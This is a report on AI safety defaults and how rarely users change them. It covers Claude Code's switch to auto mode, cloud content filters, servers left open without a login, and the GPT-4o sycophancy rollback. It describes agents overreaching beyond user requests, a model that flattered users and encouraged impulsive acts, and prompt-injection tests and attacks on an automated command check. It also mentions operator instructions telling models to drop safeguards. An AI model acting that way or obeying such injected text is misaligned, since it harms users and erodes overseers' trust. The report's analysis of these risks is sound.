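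An experiment that Anthropic commissioned tested attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (The command never ran.)

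Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed six that the testers had refused. Neither the testers nor the check stopped another 110, about one in ten.

Testers also did worse as prompts accumulated, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation is fatigue, though people who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

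The 13.6% may underestimate how careful people are with their own work, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and were probably keen to finish. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than others. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and people tend to describe themselves as more attentive than they are. Of the survey's respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully.

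Research unrelated to Anthropic's product has found similar results. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Salerno et al., 2026) describes an experiment with 113 participants in which a simulated agent took actions beyond what the user had requested. Participants explicitly approved most of those actions when prompted.

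Part of the problem is that some permission prompts give users too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to auto-approve, and 31 of the 290 involved such prompts. For example, a prompt may show only the name of a script and not the instruction inside it that deletes the files, so even a careful reader could approve it. These are counts of accidents, so they can't show whether auto-approve is riskier per hour of use.

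Anthropic published the 97% figure and the tester experiment to justify making auto mode the default, so it had a reason to choose evidence that makes manual approval look weak. In a more cautious earlier engineering post, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% and conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. At that point, the automated check missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions collected from real sessions. The testers did much worse than that, but a careful expert might have missed fewer.

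The August article also compares real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The comparison also excludes unflagged sessions, so it can't show how often either mode leads to harm.

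If the testers' catch rate held in real use, keeping more people on manual prompts would add little protection. Suppose prompts are on in 75% of sessions, users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands when they see a prompt, and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions. The prompts would then stop about 10% of dangerous commands:

*0.75 × 0.136 = 0.10*

Even if nobody bypassed a prompt, the share of dangerous commands stopped would rise only to 13.6%. If users instead caught half of the dangerous commands they saw, prompts in 75% of sessions would stop about 38% of all such commands.

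## How often do companies and self-hosters change the safety settings of the models they run?

A developer who bypasses permission prompts mostly risks their own files, but an operator's settings also affect other people, such as customers using a shop's chatbot or colleagues sharing a company's server. Some operators pay a provider such as Microsoft or Google for access to a model, while others download a model and run it themselves, with no provider to add a filter.

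### Content filters at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and runs a filter that checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm and rates the severity as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the filter blocks anything rated medium or high, according to Telkom University's *Content filtering with Azure AI Studio*. Customers can tighten it to block low-severity content too, or loosen it to block only high-severity content.

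Loosening the filter used to be harder. In 2024, customers needed Microsoft's approval to block only high-severity content. By early 2025, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, every customer could do this, and only turning filters partly or fully off required approval. Only "managed customers" could apply for full control, and Microsoft wasn't accepting new managed customers then. Approved customers could also have the filter label harmful content without blocking it, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio*.

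Two other protections were also on by default, and any customer could switch them off. One detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, and the other detects copyrighted text and code. But in some cases, customers who switched them off would lose Microsoft's promise to defend them against copyright claims, much as British pension savers lost a benefit by opting out.

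Google has also loosened its filters by changing the default. By default, it used to block content with a medium or higher probability of being unsafe. Google's *Safety settings* now describes the adjustable filters as off by default because of the model's "inherent safety". According to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, this applies to Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models. Google still blocks what it calls core harms, such as content that endangers children, and customers can't change that.

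If 95% of customers at each company kept the default, the adjustable filter would be on for at least 95% of Microsoft's customers but at most 5% of Google's, because it is on by default at Microsoft and off by default at Google. The models' trained refusals, which are separate from the filter, would still apply to both groups.

The change rate would also mean different things for Gemini and Azure. Gemini customers who change the default filter can only make it stricter, while Azure customers can make it stricter or looser. Some Gemini customers who never chose a threshold may also have lost their filter when they moved to a newer model, without changing any safety setting.

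These rules don't show how many customers change the settings. Public code could give a rough estimate for Gemini, since developers can set its thresholds in their own programs, but companies keep most of their code private. Azure customers can adjust the filter with sliders in a console, which leaves no public trace.

Customers might change the filter thresholds to try to stop a model from refusing ordinary requests. In *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, Mujtaba (2026) asked for help on Microsoft's support site with a service that booked medical appointments and ran a job portal. The model kept refusing ordinary requests even with the filters for violence and self-harm at their loosest self-service level. The refusals may have come from the model itself, in which case no filter setting would have stopped them.

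The other customer had the opposite problem. Mohanty (2026), a moderator for Microsoft, summarised the case of a customer whose filter had a high threshold, so it blocked only the most severe content. The customer suspected that sensitive prompts were getting through, and Microsoft supplied settings that blocked them. Two cases can't show how common either problem is, especially since customers happy with a filter have no reason to contact support. But neither customer seems to have wanted to cause harm, since one needed the product to work and the other was worried about what it might let through.

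### Model servers without a login

The closest match to a shared default password is the lack of a built-in login in Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models. Anyone who can reach an unprotected Ollama server can use its models at the owner's expense. But according to its *FAQ*, Ollama by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so an owner who changes nothing is safe from strangers. The routers that Ye and colleagues tested were similarly closed to the internet by default.

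One way owners can expose an Ollama server is by changing the listening address so that the program accepts connections from every network the machine is on. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) describes people who do this to use the model from another computer and then "move on with their lives". They have changed a protective default without adding the login they now need.

The other way is to install Ollama with Docker, a tool that runs programs in isolated containers. The standard command in Ollama's *Docker* page connects a port in the container to one on the host machine. Elestio's *175,000 Ollama Servers Are Wide Open Right Now* warns that Docker's usual port setting accepts connections from every network the machine is on. On a home computer, the router will usually still block connections from the internet. On a rented cloud server with a public address, the same command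 can make the model reachable from the internet, and Docker may route the traffic around the owner's firewall rules.

Owners who paste in that command are much like router owners who keep the factory password, because neither group has made a choice about security, whereas owners who change the listening address have made a wrong one. A scan can't show how many owners belong to each group, because their servers look the same from the outside.

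### What the scans found

In April 2025, Hou, Han and colleagues used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected services, to find 320,102 self-hosted AI services (*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, 2025). They sent requests, without logging in, to a sample of the servers running each product. They describe Ollama as open to the public by default, but according to its FAQ, it isn't. For *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr searched public records of website certificates for names beginning with words such as "ai" or "llm" and checked which of the servers at those names were open.

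| Software | Open without a login, FOFA search | Open without a login, search by name |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 309 of 384 (80%) | 1,652 of over 5,200 (about 31%) |
| Open WebUI | 2 of 381 (0.5%) | 24 of over 12,000 (0.2%) |
| Flowise | Not tested | 92 of over 2,650 (about 3%) |
| Langflow | Not tested | 25 of over 300 (about 8%) |

The two Ollama figures differ partly because the researchers used different tests. Hou and colleagues counted servers that responded to various kinds of request to get their 80%, and only 57% would generate text. Marr sent the word "Hello" and counted only the servers that replied.

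The rest of the difference probably comes from the owners. More than 210,000 of the services that Hou and colleagues found had no valid domain name, so Marr's search would have missed such servers. People who register a name and obtain a certificate have put more work into their server, and may also have added a login. If so, up to two thirds of the owners in Marr's sample had added protection that the software didn't provide, although some of the servers that didn't respond may have been slow or broken.

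Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often use with Ollama, comes with a login, and both scans found that almost every server required it. The contrast with Ollama is very large, but it doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the default. Different people may choose the two products, and people who run Ollama can't simply switch a login on. They have to set up a proxy, a separate server that checks a password before passing requests along. In Hou and colleagues' scan, some Open WebUI servers may also have failed to respond because the part being tested wasn't reachable. Still, a difference this large suggests that operators mostly keep a login that comes with the software, and that many don't add one when it is missing.

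Ollama's maintainers have so far left it to owners to protect their servers. According to LeakIX, users had been asking for a built-in login since October 2023, and in September 2024 Ollama's founder rejected a working version and recommended a proxy. LeakIX, which found 12,269 Ollama servers open without a login, objects that "nobody does it". The count doesn't show this, because it excludes servers with a working proxy, and Marr's results suggest that some owners do add protection. But LeakIX has a good precedent for changing the default. MongoDB, a database program, used to ship without a login, and its makers changed that after attackers wiped more than 27,000 databases in January 2017.

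### Why the number of exposed servers isn't a rate

Internet scans can't detect Ollama when it is reachable only from the owner's machine, so they can't show what share of owners expose it. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama hosts on the public internet over 293 days. That would be about 18% of installations if there were a million, but less than 2% if there were ten million.

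SentinelLABS saw 36% of those hosts only once, and the 13% that it saw more than 100 times accounted for 76% of its observations. Some of the rest may have been short experiments or the same machines under new internet addresses. A count taken on one day would have been much lower than 175,108.

The choice of search engine makes an even larger difference. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack repeated a search that had found 1,139 Ollama servers in September 2025 and got more than 25,000 in April 2026, probably partly because the search engine had become better at recognising Ollama. FOFA had found 155,423 Ollama servers a year earlier, so the 1,139 was clearly far too low. In May 2026, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* passed on an estimate about twice FOFA's.

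Even a real increase in exposed servers wouldn't mean that owners had become more careless. If the number of Ollama users doubled and the same share exposed their servers, the number of exposed servers would double too.

### Agents and their tools

OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that can use its owner's email and other accounts, has safer defaults than Ollama. OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* says the agent accepts only local connections on an ordinary computer. The agent also requires a login by default, and the setup program generates a token, which works like a unique default password on a router. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* adds that the agent won't start on a wider network without a login. Owners can turn off the login, but the setup program doesn't offer that option.

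OpenClaw spread quickly in January 2026, and by the end of the month Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* had found 21,639 copies reachable from the internet. Most still required a token, so the typical owner of an exposed copy had somehow made it reachable but had kept the login. Opening the agent to other networks let owners use it from elsewhere, while removing the token would have saved them very little effort.

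It is harder to say how many of these owners had changed the listening address themselves. Techzine reports SecurityScorecard's finding that OpenClaw listened on all networks by default, whereas Censys says it listened only locally. Both could be right, because the default depends on how the owner installs it. OpenClaw's current documentation says that in a container it listens on all networks unless the owner changes the setting. Another version of the documentation says it listened only inside the container, so Docker users had to change the address to reach it from outside. One owner could therefore have exposed an agent by changing the default, and another could have exposed an identical agent by keeping it. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, lists mistakes with Docker, installation on cloud servers and the owner's deliberate choice as reasons for exposure.

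The number of exposed copies has also grown with the number of users. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports more than 40,000 exposed copies in the first 24 hours of scanning, and *ASTELD* cites reports of over 500,000 by late March. These figures count copies of the program rather than owners, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that 40,214 copies shared 28,663 internet addresses.

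Agents also connect to servers that give them tools, such as a way to search a customer database. Many of these servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Its first version didn't require a login for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (41%) let anyone use their tools without a login.

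Leaving out a login may have been a reasonable choice for many of the open servers' owners. Most of the servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names and home or office addresses. Its owner had meant it for internal use and left out the login by mistake.

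*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a later scan of 414 MCP servers, 91.8% of which lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting access to an account without sharing its password. This figure doesn't measure how many servers were open to anyone, because a server without OAuth can still require a fixed key. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 70% of servers lacked OAuth, but only 41% had no login at all.

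Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers seen in one scan were gone three days later. Owners of such short-lived servers have little time to change any settings. Servers taken down after a weekend with their original settings would show 100% persistence, but that would be little evidence of inertia.

### Copies of models that refuse less

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. People have made versions that refuse fewer requests and put them online, often labeled "uncensored". Someone who downloads one doesn't need to know how to alter a model and may never change a setting.

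Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use these versions. One person may try ten versions and keep none, and automated systems may download the same file every time they start. Downloads can also undercount users, because a company can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. Counts of published versions can be too high as well, since several may be the same altered model in different file sizes.

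A SentinelLABS scan of 175,108 hosts exposed to the internet found at least 201 with standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to drop its safeguards. That is about 0.1% of the hosts, but it is a minimum, because the researchers could see only instructions that the servers revealed. A model that someone had retrained to refuse less might not need such instructions. People who use these models privately, on servers the scan didn't cover, may also behave differently.

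The instructions had standardised wording, which suggests that many of these operators copied them or got them with the model. Altered models have weak refusals by default, so inertia keeps the safeguards off. Users make the important choice earlier, when they pick a model to download, and a survey limited to changed settings would miss it.

### Do professionals change more than consumers?

Professional operators probably change defaults more often than consumers, if only because configuring software is part of their job. In Cui and Stolfo's 2010 scan, enterprise network equipment was far less likely than provider-issued equipment to still have its factory password. Marr's results for Ollama also suggest this, since the servers with proper names were open less often than those in Hou and colleagues' broader sample.

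Servers on professional equipment can be left open too. Many of the open Ollama servers that LeakIX found were at large cloud companies, including 1,686 at Amazon and 1,004 at the German company Hetzner. Individuals also rent cloud servers, so this doesn't show that businesses ran them. SentinelLABS reported that 56% of the hosts it found were on the networks of telecom companies, including home internet providers, though the share was 32% when the hosts were grouped differently.

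Operators seem to loosen the defaults that get in the way of their work and keep the rest. They open a server to other networks because they need to reach it, but most owners of exposed OpenClaw servers kept the token. Some operators also tighten defaults to control what other people do. For example, companies can use GitHub's settings to stop staff from skipping permission prompts.

A company might loosen its chatbot's content filter to avoid losing customers by refusing too much, or tighten it to protect its reputation. Companies are probably quicker to loosen filters than to tighten them, because excessive refusals are easier to notice than harmful answers. If a filter blocks appointment bookings, customers will complain the same day, but a harmful answer may attract no attention until someone makes it public.

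## What changes when the developer can alter the default after release?

A company that loosens its chatbot's content filter affects its own customers, while the developer of an AI product can change a default for everyone who uses it, including people who signed up years ago and have never opened the settings. Router manufacturers can rarely do this. So even if people are equally passive about both products, leaving the settings alone usually preserves a router's original default but may not preserve an AI product's.

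### Where a product keeps its settings

A router stores its settings in its own memory. The factory sets the administrator password, which stays until someone changes it on that unit. If the manufacturer later regrets its choice, it can set a better password on new routers, but those already in homes keep the old one.

A hosted AI product runs on the developer's servers and usually stores only the settings a user has chosen. For the rest, it uses the developer's current default. The developer can change that default through a central update, which affects products already in use without any action by the user. Users and administrators can guard against this with a pinned setting, a value they fix explicitly so that a new default doesn't replace it.

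The technical difference between a default that stays fixed and one the developer can change later can be very small. Anthropic offers a version of Claude that works inside Slack, an office messaging app. Slack workspaces connected before September 2026 kept the Claude model that was the default on the day they connected, much as a router keeps its factory password. For workspaces connected since then, the model changes whenever Anthropic changes the default. In both cases, nobody in the workspace has chosen a model.

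Claude Code runs on the user's computer but takes some instructions from Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic, when a terminal session starts, the program first checks whether the user typed a permission mode at launch, then whether a settings file names one, and only then uses the built-in default. A new default therefore affects only people who haven't chosen a mode in either of those ways. They also need a recent version, because versions from before the change still default to Manual. Someone who never updates Claude Code keeps the old default, like a router owner.

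### Claude Code's switch to auto mode

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it described Manual mode, the existing default, as "purposefully conservative" and safe. On 7 August, it announced that it was replacing that default for most individual subscribers. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported a week later that the change had taken effect.

| Date in 2026 | Change to auto mode | Who it affected |
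|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Available as a preview for those who chose it | Team plans, for smaller organisations |
| 10 July | Generally available, still by choice | All users |
| 14 August | Default for new sessions | Pro and Max (individual subscriptions) and Team plans |
| 25 September | Default for interactive sessions | People using Claude through other companies' clouds, or with usage reporting off |
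| 28 September | Default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions | Every plan and provider |
| 29 September | Default for some unattended runs | Scripts on other companies' clouds, or with usage reporting off |
| 16 October | Unattended runs returned to Manual | The same scripts |

On 14 August, new Claude Code sessions began starting in auto mode for people on Pro, Max and Team plans who had never saved a permission mode, with a notice about the change. People who had saved a different mode kept it, though Anthropic said Claude Code might show them a one-time prompt to switch. If they declined, their setting stayed the same. Nothing changed for organisations whose Team administrator had pinned a mode for everyone.

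Anthropic delayed the switch for enterprise customers, and for those who reach Claude through its API or another company's cloud, to give their administrators time to review the change. It planned to switch them within about a month of the announcement, but according to the release notes the change came in late September, about six weeks after the first switch. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health data, are still exempt, and their sessions start in Manual unless someone chooses another mode.

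A developer can quickly undo a central update, as Anthropic did with unattended runs of Claude Code. In these runs, a script starts the program and nobody is there to answer a prompt, so in Manual mode the program refuses any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged for something else to approve it. For 17 days, some of these runs started in auto mode and could take such actions after an automated check. Anthropic then changed the default back, and its release notes don't give a reason. Returning to the stricter default also had a downside, because scripts that people wrote during those 17 days might have stopped working properly.

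On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode, which first became the default in a tool for programmers, would become the default the following week in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. The change would therefore reach people who had never used a programming tool. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it reached their organisations.

The switch loosened review for some users and tightened it for others. For someone who had approved each command in Manual mode, an automated check took over most of that work. But many Claude Code users had written rules broad enough to let almost any command run. Auto mode sets those rules aside while it is on, so commands that used to run without review now go through a check. Anyone who launches the program with an instruction to bypass all prompts sees no difference, because that instruction overrides the default.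 The update therefore missed some of the least protected users, because Anthropic respected the choice they had made.

The change also moved some people who preferred Manual. Until August, they had no reason to save that preference because Manual was already the default, so their settings looked the same as those of people who had never thought about it. The notice gave them a chance to object. They could press Shift+Tab to return a session to Manual, but they had to save a setting to keep it for later sessions. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many people saved that setting, or how many agreed to switch when asked.

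### One million users

A hypothetical example shows why it matters where a product stores its setting. Suppose a product has one million users and ships with manual approval as its default. 900,000 users have never chosen a mode, 40,000 have pinned manual approval, and 60,000 have pinned something else. The supplier then makes an automated check the default, and users who pinned a setting keep it.

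If each device stores its own default, as a router does, the 900,000 stay on manual approval unless they adopt the new setting themselves. If the product looks up the default from the developer, they all move to the automated check unless they switch back. Let *r* be the share of the 900,000 who act. The number on manual approval is then:

*default stored on each device: 40,000 + 900,000 × (1 − r)*

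*default looked up from the developer: 40,000 + 900,000 × r*

| Share of the 900,000 who act | On manual approval, default stored on device | On manual approval, default looked up from developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 931,000 | 49,000 |
| 5% | 895,000 | 85,000 |
| 20% | 760,000 | 220,000 |
| 50% | 490,000 | 490,000 |

Before the change, 94% of users had manual approval. If 5% of the undecided users act, that share falls to 89.5% when devices store the default, but to 8.5% when a hosted product looks it up. When fewer of them act, more users keep the old setting on devices, but fewer keep it on the hosted product.

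After switching users to a new default, a developer could truthfully say that 95% of them kept the default, even if very few still had the setting they started with. Anyone reporting a persistence figure for an AI product therefore has to specify which default it refers to and when that default took effect. Broadband Genie's router surveys don't have this problem, because manufacturers normally don't change a router's factory password after selling it.

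A central update differs from the changes that earlier research on defaults mostly studied. In Madrian and Shea's study of retirement plans, for example, automatic enrollment applied only to new employees. A central update is more like enrolling the entire workforce at once and sending everyone a letter explaining how to opt out.

The share of users who switch back probably also depends on the direction of the change. Moving from Manual to auto mode removes interruptions, so people who don't think about safety have little reason to return. Moving the other way would bring back prompts that many users had already shown they would get rid of. A developer's change to a looser default is therefore likely to last longer than a change to a stricter one, unless the developer also stops users from changing it.

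### A change to the model itself

A developer can also alter a model's behavior without changing any settings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it far too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

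OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had decided the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI had not intended to make the model sycophantic. It had combined several changes that each looked useful, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that together these changes had weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Its usual tests looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process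 and launched the new version anyway.

If a researcher had surveyed ChatGPT users that weekend, nearly all of them could truthfully have said that they hadn't changed a safety setting, but their answers would have been useless because the model's behaviour had changed anyway. Ordinary users could not switch back to the older behaviour, so the number who would have done so is unknown. New firmware could similarly make a router less secure, but it would not change the password that the surveys ask about.

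A model's trained behaviour can also matter more than the setting that people watch. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to see whether instructions hidden in web pages and other content could trick coding agents into harmful actions. In auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. With permission prompts and checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. The setting made almost no difference in this test because the models resisted nearly every attack. The setting mattered much more for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with an automated reviewer. If a future Claude model were easier to trick, someone who kept the same permission mode could lose a lot of protection without noticing.

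### Pinning a model, and how long a pin lasts

Businesses that build on a model can protect themselves from some of these changes by pinning a version. OpenAI and Anthropic both give model versions their own names, and a program that requests a particular version keeps getting it after the developer releases a newer one. Other names refer to the latest model in a family. A program that uses one of these names gets whichever model the developer currently assigns to it, so the program's behaviour can change suddenly when the developer reassigns the name.

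Organisations can also delay model changes for their staff. In September 2026, Anthropic added a Claude Code setting that lets administrators approve exact model versions and blocks new releases until someone adds them to the list. This gives the organisation time to test a new model, but it also keeps staff on an older one that may have flaws the new one has fixed. If nobody updates the list, a restriction that began as a careful decision gradually becomes neglect, as when an old router is left on outdated encryption.

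Unlike a router's factory setting, a pinned model version usually has an end date, because running old models uses the developer's money and computing capacity. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, then restored it for paying users within days after many complained. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so even users who preferred that model had to switch to another.

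Developers retire options in different ways, and the choice affects safety. On 31 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would remove a faster mode of its model Opus 4.8 at the end of November. Requests for that mode would then fail with an error instead of running at the standard speed. An error is inconvenient, but it forces the customer to notice the change and make a decision. If the developer substitutes another model, the service keeps working, and the customer may not realise that it behaves differently.

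Developers sometimes override a pin even while the old option is still available. On 9 November, Anthropic moved people on Pro and Max plans who had saved Fable 5.1 as their model to the newer Fable 5.2, and they had to use a command to switch back. Team and Enterprise users moved only once their organisation allowed it. In August, by contrast, Anthropic had kept people's saved permission modes and asked before changing them. A pin therefore depends on the developer's willingness to respect it, and a developer may respect pins for one setting but not for another in the same product.

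A change to Anthropic's main Claude app combines these approaches. According to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*, the app will merge ordinary chat with Cowork, its tool for longer tasks. The merged version was due to turn on for existing Team organisations on 1 December 2026 unless an owner had chosen to keep it off. That choice holds until 1 February 2027, when Anthropic retires the separate version and moves everyone who is still on it. The change affects where Claude runs code, but it isn't a safety setting.

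### Laws that apply when a device is sold

Governments have addressed router passwords by regulating what manufacturers may sell. In 2020, the European standards body ETSI published EN 303 645, a voluntary standard for connected consumer devices that rules out shared default passwords. A UK law that follows the same rule has applied to new devices since April 2024.

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require most connected products newly placed on the EU market to be secure by default. Where applicable, manufacturers will have to switch on automatic security updates, though owners will be able to opt out. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, including those in older products. But products that reached the market before the 2027 date won't have to meet the design rules unless someone substantially modifies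 them afterwards.

None of these rules changes the password on a router that is already in someone's home. Suppose a law takes effect when every router in a country has a shared default password, that owners replace 15% of the remaining old routers each year, and that nobody changes a password. The share of old routers left after five years would be:

*0.85⁵ = 0.44*

44% of the original routers would still be in use with a shared password even if every manufacturer had obeyed the law from the first day. BT's old hubs also stayed in use in Leeds.

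New devices seem to have improved, at least among popular brands. For *Am I Just Dumb?*, van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues (2026) bought six bestselling smart devices in the Netherlands, including a camera, a printer and a smart speaker but no router. They found no factory password shared between units. The closest match was the printer's PIN, which was unique to each unit. Six devices can't show that the laws caused this, and the researchers say only that they could not find a shared password, which doesn't prove there was none.

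Advice to owners is out of date. The researchers gave 28 people official advice to change a device's default password and watched them try to follow it on three devices each. In 50 of the 84 attempts, participants found the password for their online account with the manufacturer rather than one for the device, and in 49 of those they concluded that they had followed the advice. In another 33 attempts, they found no password setting. Only one attempt led to a password on the device itself, the printer's PIN. Someone who mistook the account password for a device password could sincerely report in a survey that they had changed the default password on a device that never had one.

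The same team had earlier found a version of this problem in instruction manuals and online help. *Easier Said Than Done* (van Harten, Hernández Gañán and colleagues, 2023) compared four common pieces of official security advice with this material for 40 home devices. Owners could not follow all four for any device. For 36 devices, the material supported at most two, usually the ones about installing updates. In their 2026 paper, the researchers argue that campaigns should either work with manufacturers or be replaced by secure defaults that require no action from the owner.

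A rule that covers only the default at the time of sale works for routers because the factory password rarely changes afterwards. It would protect users of a hosted AI product much less. A developer could satisfy the rule by launching with a strict default, then replace it a month later for everyone who hadn't pinned it. To have the same effect, a rule for AI products would also have to cover later changes to existing accounts.

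### What central updates don't reach

Developers lose control of the default when they let people download a model. They can publish a safer version or stop offering the old one, but they can't delete the copies people have saved or force anyone to replace them. Updating the original also doesn't change copies that people have altered to refuse less. A downloaded model is therefore more like an old router than like ChatGPT, except that its owner can copy it any number of times and it never wears out.

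Developers can also prevent users from changing a safeguard. In auto mode, Claude Code stops relying on the automated check and goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. Users can't change those numbers, so everyone in auto mode keeps this safeguard, whatever their habits. They can leave auto mode, however, and Anthropic can change the numbers at any time.

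Even when a safeguard is part of a setting, the developer can change it without renaming the setting. In September, Anthropic moved much of auto mode's checking to its own servers and made some commands that had previously run without review wait for it. Someone who pinned auto mode in August therefore fixed only the choice of setting, and Anthropic can still change its rules.

Many routers install new firmware automatically, and internet providers can change settings remotely on many of the routers they supply, so some routers are less isolated than the usual comparison suggests. If the two Asian providers in Cui and Stolfo's scan had managed their devices remotely, they might have fixed most of the problem themselves. But firmware updates usually keep the owner's saved settings, because resetting the passwords would disconnect the household. An update can therefore fix a software flaw and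 still leave a shared factory password in place.

Automatic updates also remove a task that people find surprisingly hard. Van Harten and colleagues found a way to update all six of their devices, but participants could tell whether the software was current in fewer than half of their attempts. Suppliers can change some routers and some AI products after release, but not others. A router managed by an internet provider is somewhat like a hosted chatbot, while a self-hosted model is more like a router bought in a shop and never updated.

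### Fast repairs and fast mistakes

The main benefit of central updates is that they help people who would never have acted. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode's automated check, Anthropic strengthened it, and the share of test attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. However, the stronger check missed about 2% of attacks that the earlier version had caught. If something goes wrong, Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers so that new sessions start in Manual, which is faster than a router manufacturer could rely on millions of owners to respond.

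The total exposure from a bad default depends on how many people have it and for how long:

*exposure = number of users affected × days until the supplier or the user fixes it*

If the developer reverses a bad central update after four days, roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, the 900,000 undecided users in the earlier example are exposed for a total of 3.6 million user-days. If 900,000 routers have a bad default that lasts until the router is replaced, and owners replace 15% of the remaining routers each year, the average router keeps the default for more than six years. That adds up to about 2.2 billion router-days, some 600 times the exposure from the update. The two harms may differ in severity, but fast repair is clearly a large advantage.

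The calculation assumes that someone notices the mistake. ChatGPT's users could see that it had become sycophantic, and many complained. An automated check that lets through slightly more dangerous commands might not attract attention until someone lost important files, and even then the user might blame the model or themselves. As with companies' content filters, complaints are likely to make developers correct a default that is too strict sooner than one that is too loose.

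Central updates can also remove a good default at any time, whereas a router that ships with one normally keeps it. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o episode that it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Each update could have improved the model or introduced a new problem, and each affected people who had been content with the previous version. When a mistake reaches everyone within a day, there is also no unaffected group to compare against to help find out what went wrong.

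Commercial pressure could make such mistakes more likely. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, auto mode users complete about 25% more proposed code changes than other users. Early adopters may have been more productive anyway, but a developer who sees such a figure might want fewer interruptions even without any evidence about safety. Anthropic had safety evidence for its change, but another developer might not.

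Gradual release reduces these risks without giving up most of the speed. Volunteers had used auto mode for nearly five months before Anthropic made it the default for anyone, and Anthropic waited another six weeks before switching most large organisations. If a problem had appeared in August, Anthropic could have stopped the September change. Gradual release works best when the early users resemble the later ones, and here they may not have. People who choose auto mode are likely to know what it does, while those who receive it through a central update may be told about it only in a notice that they close without reading.
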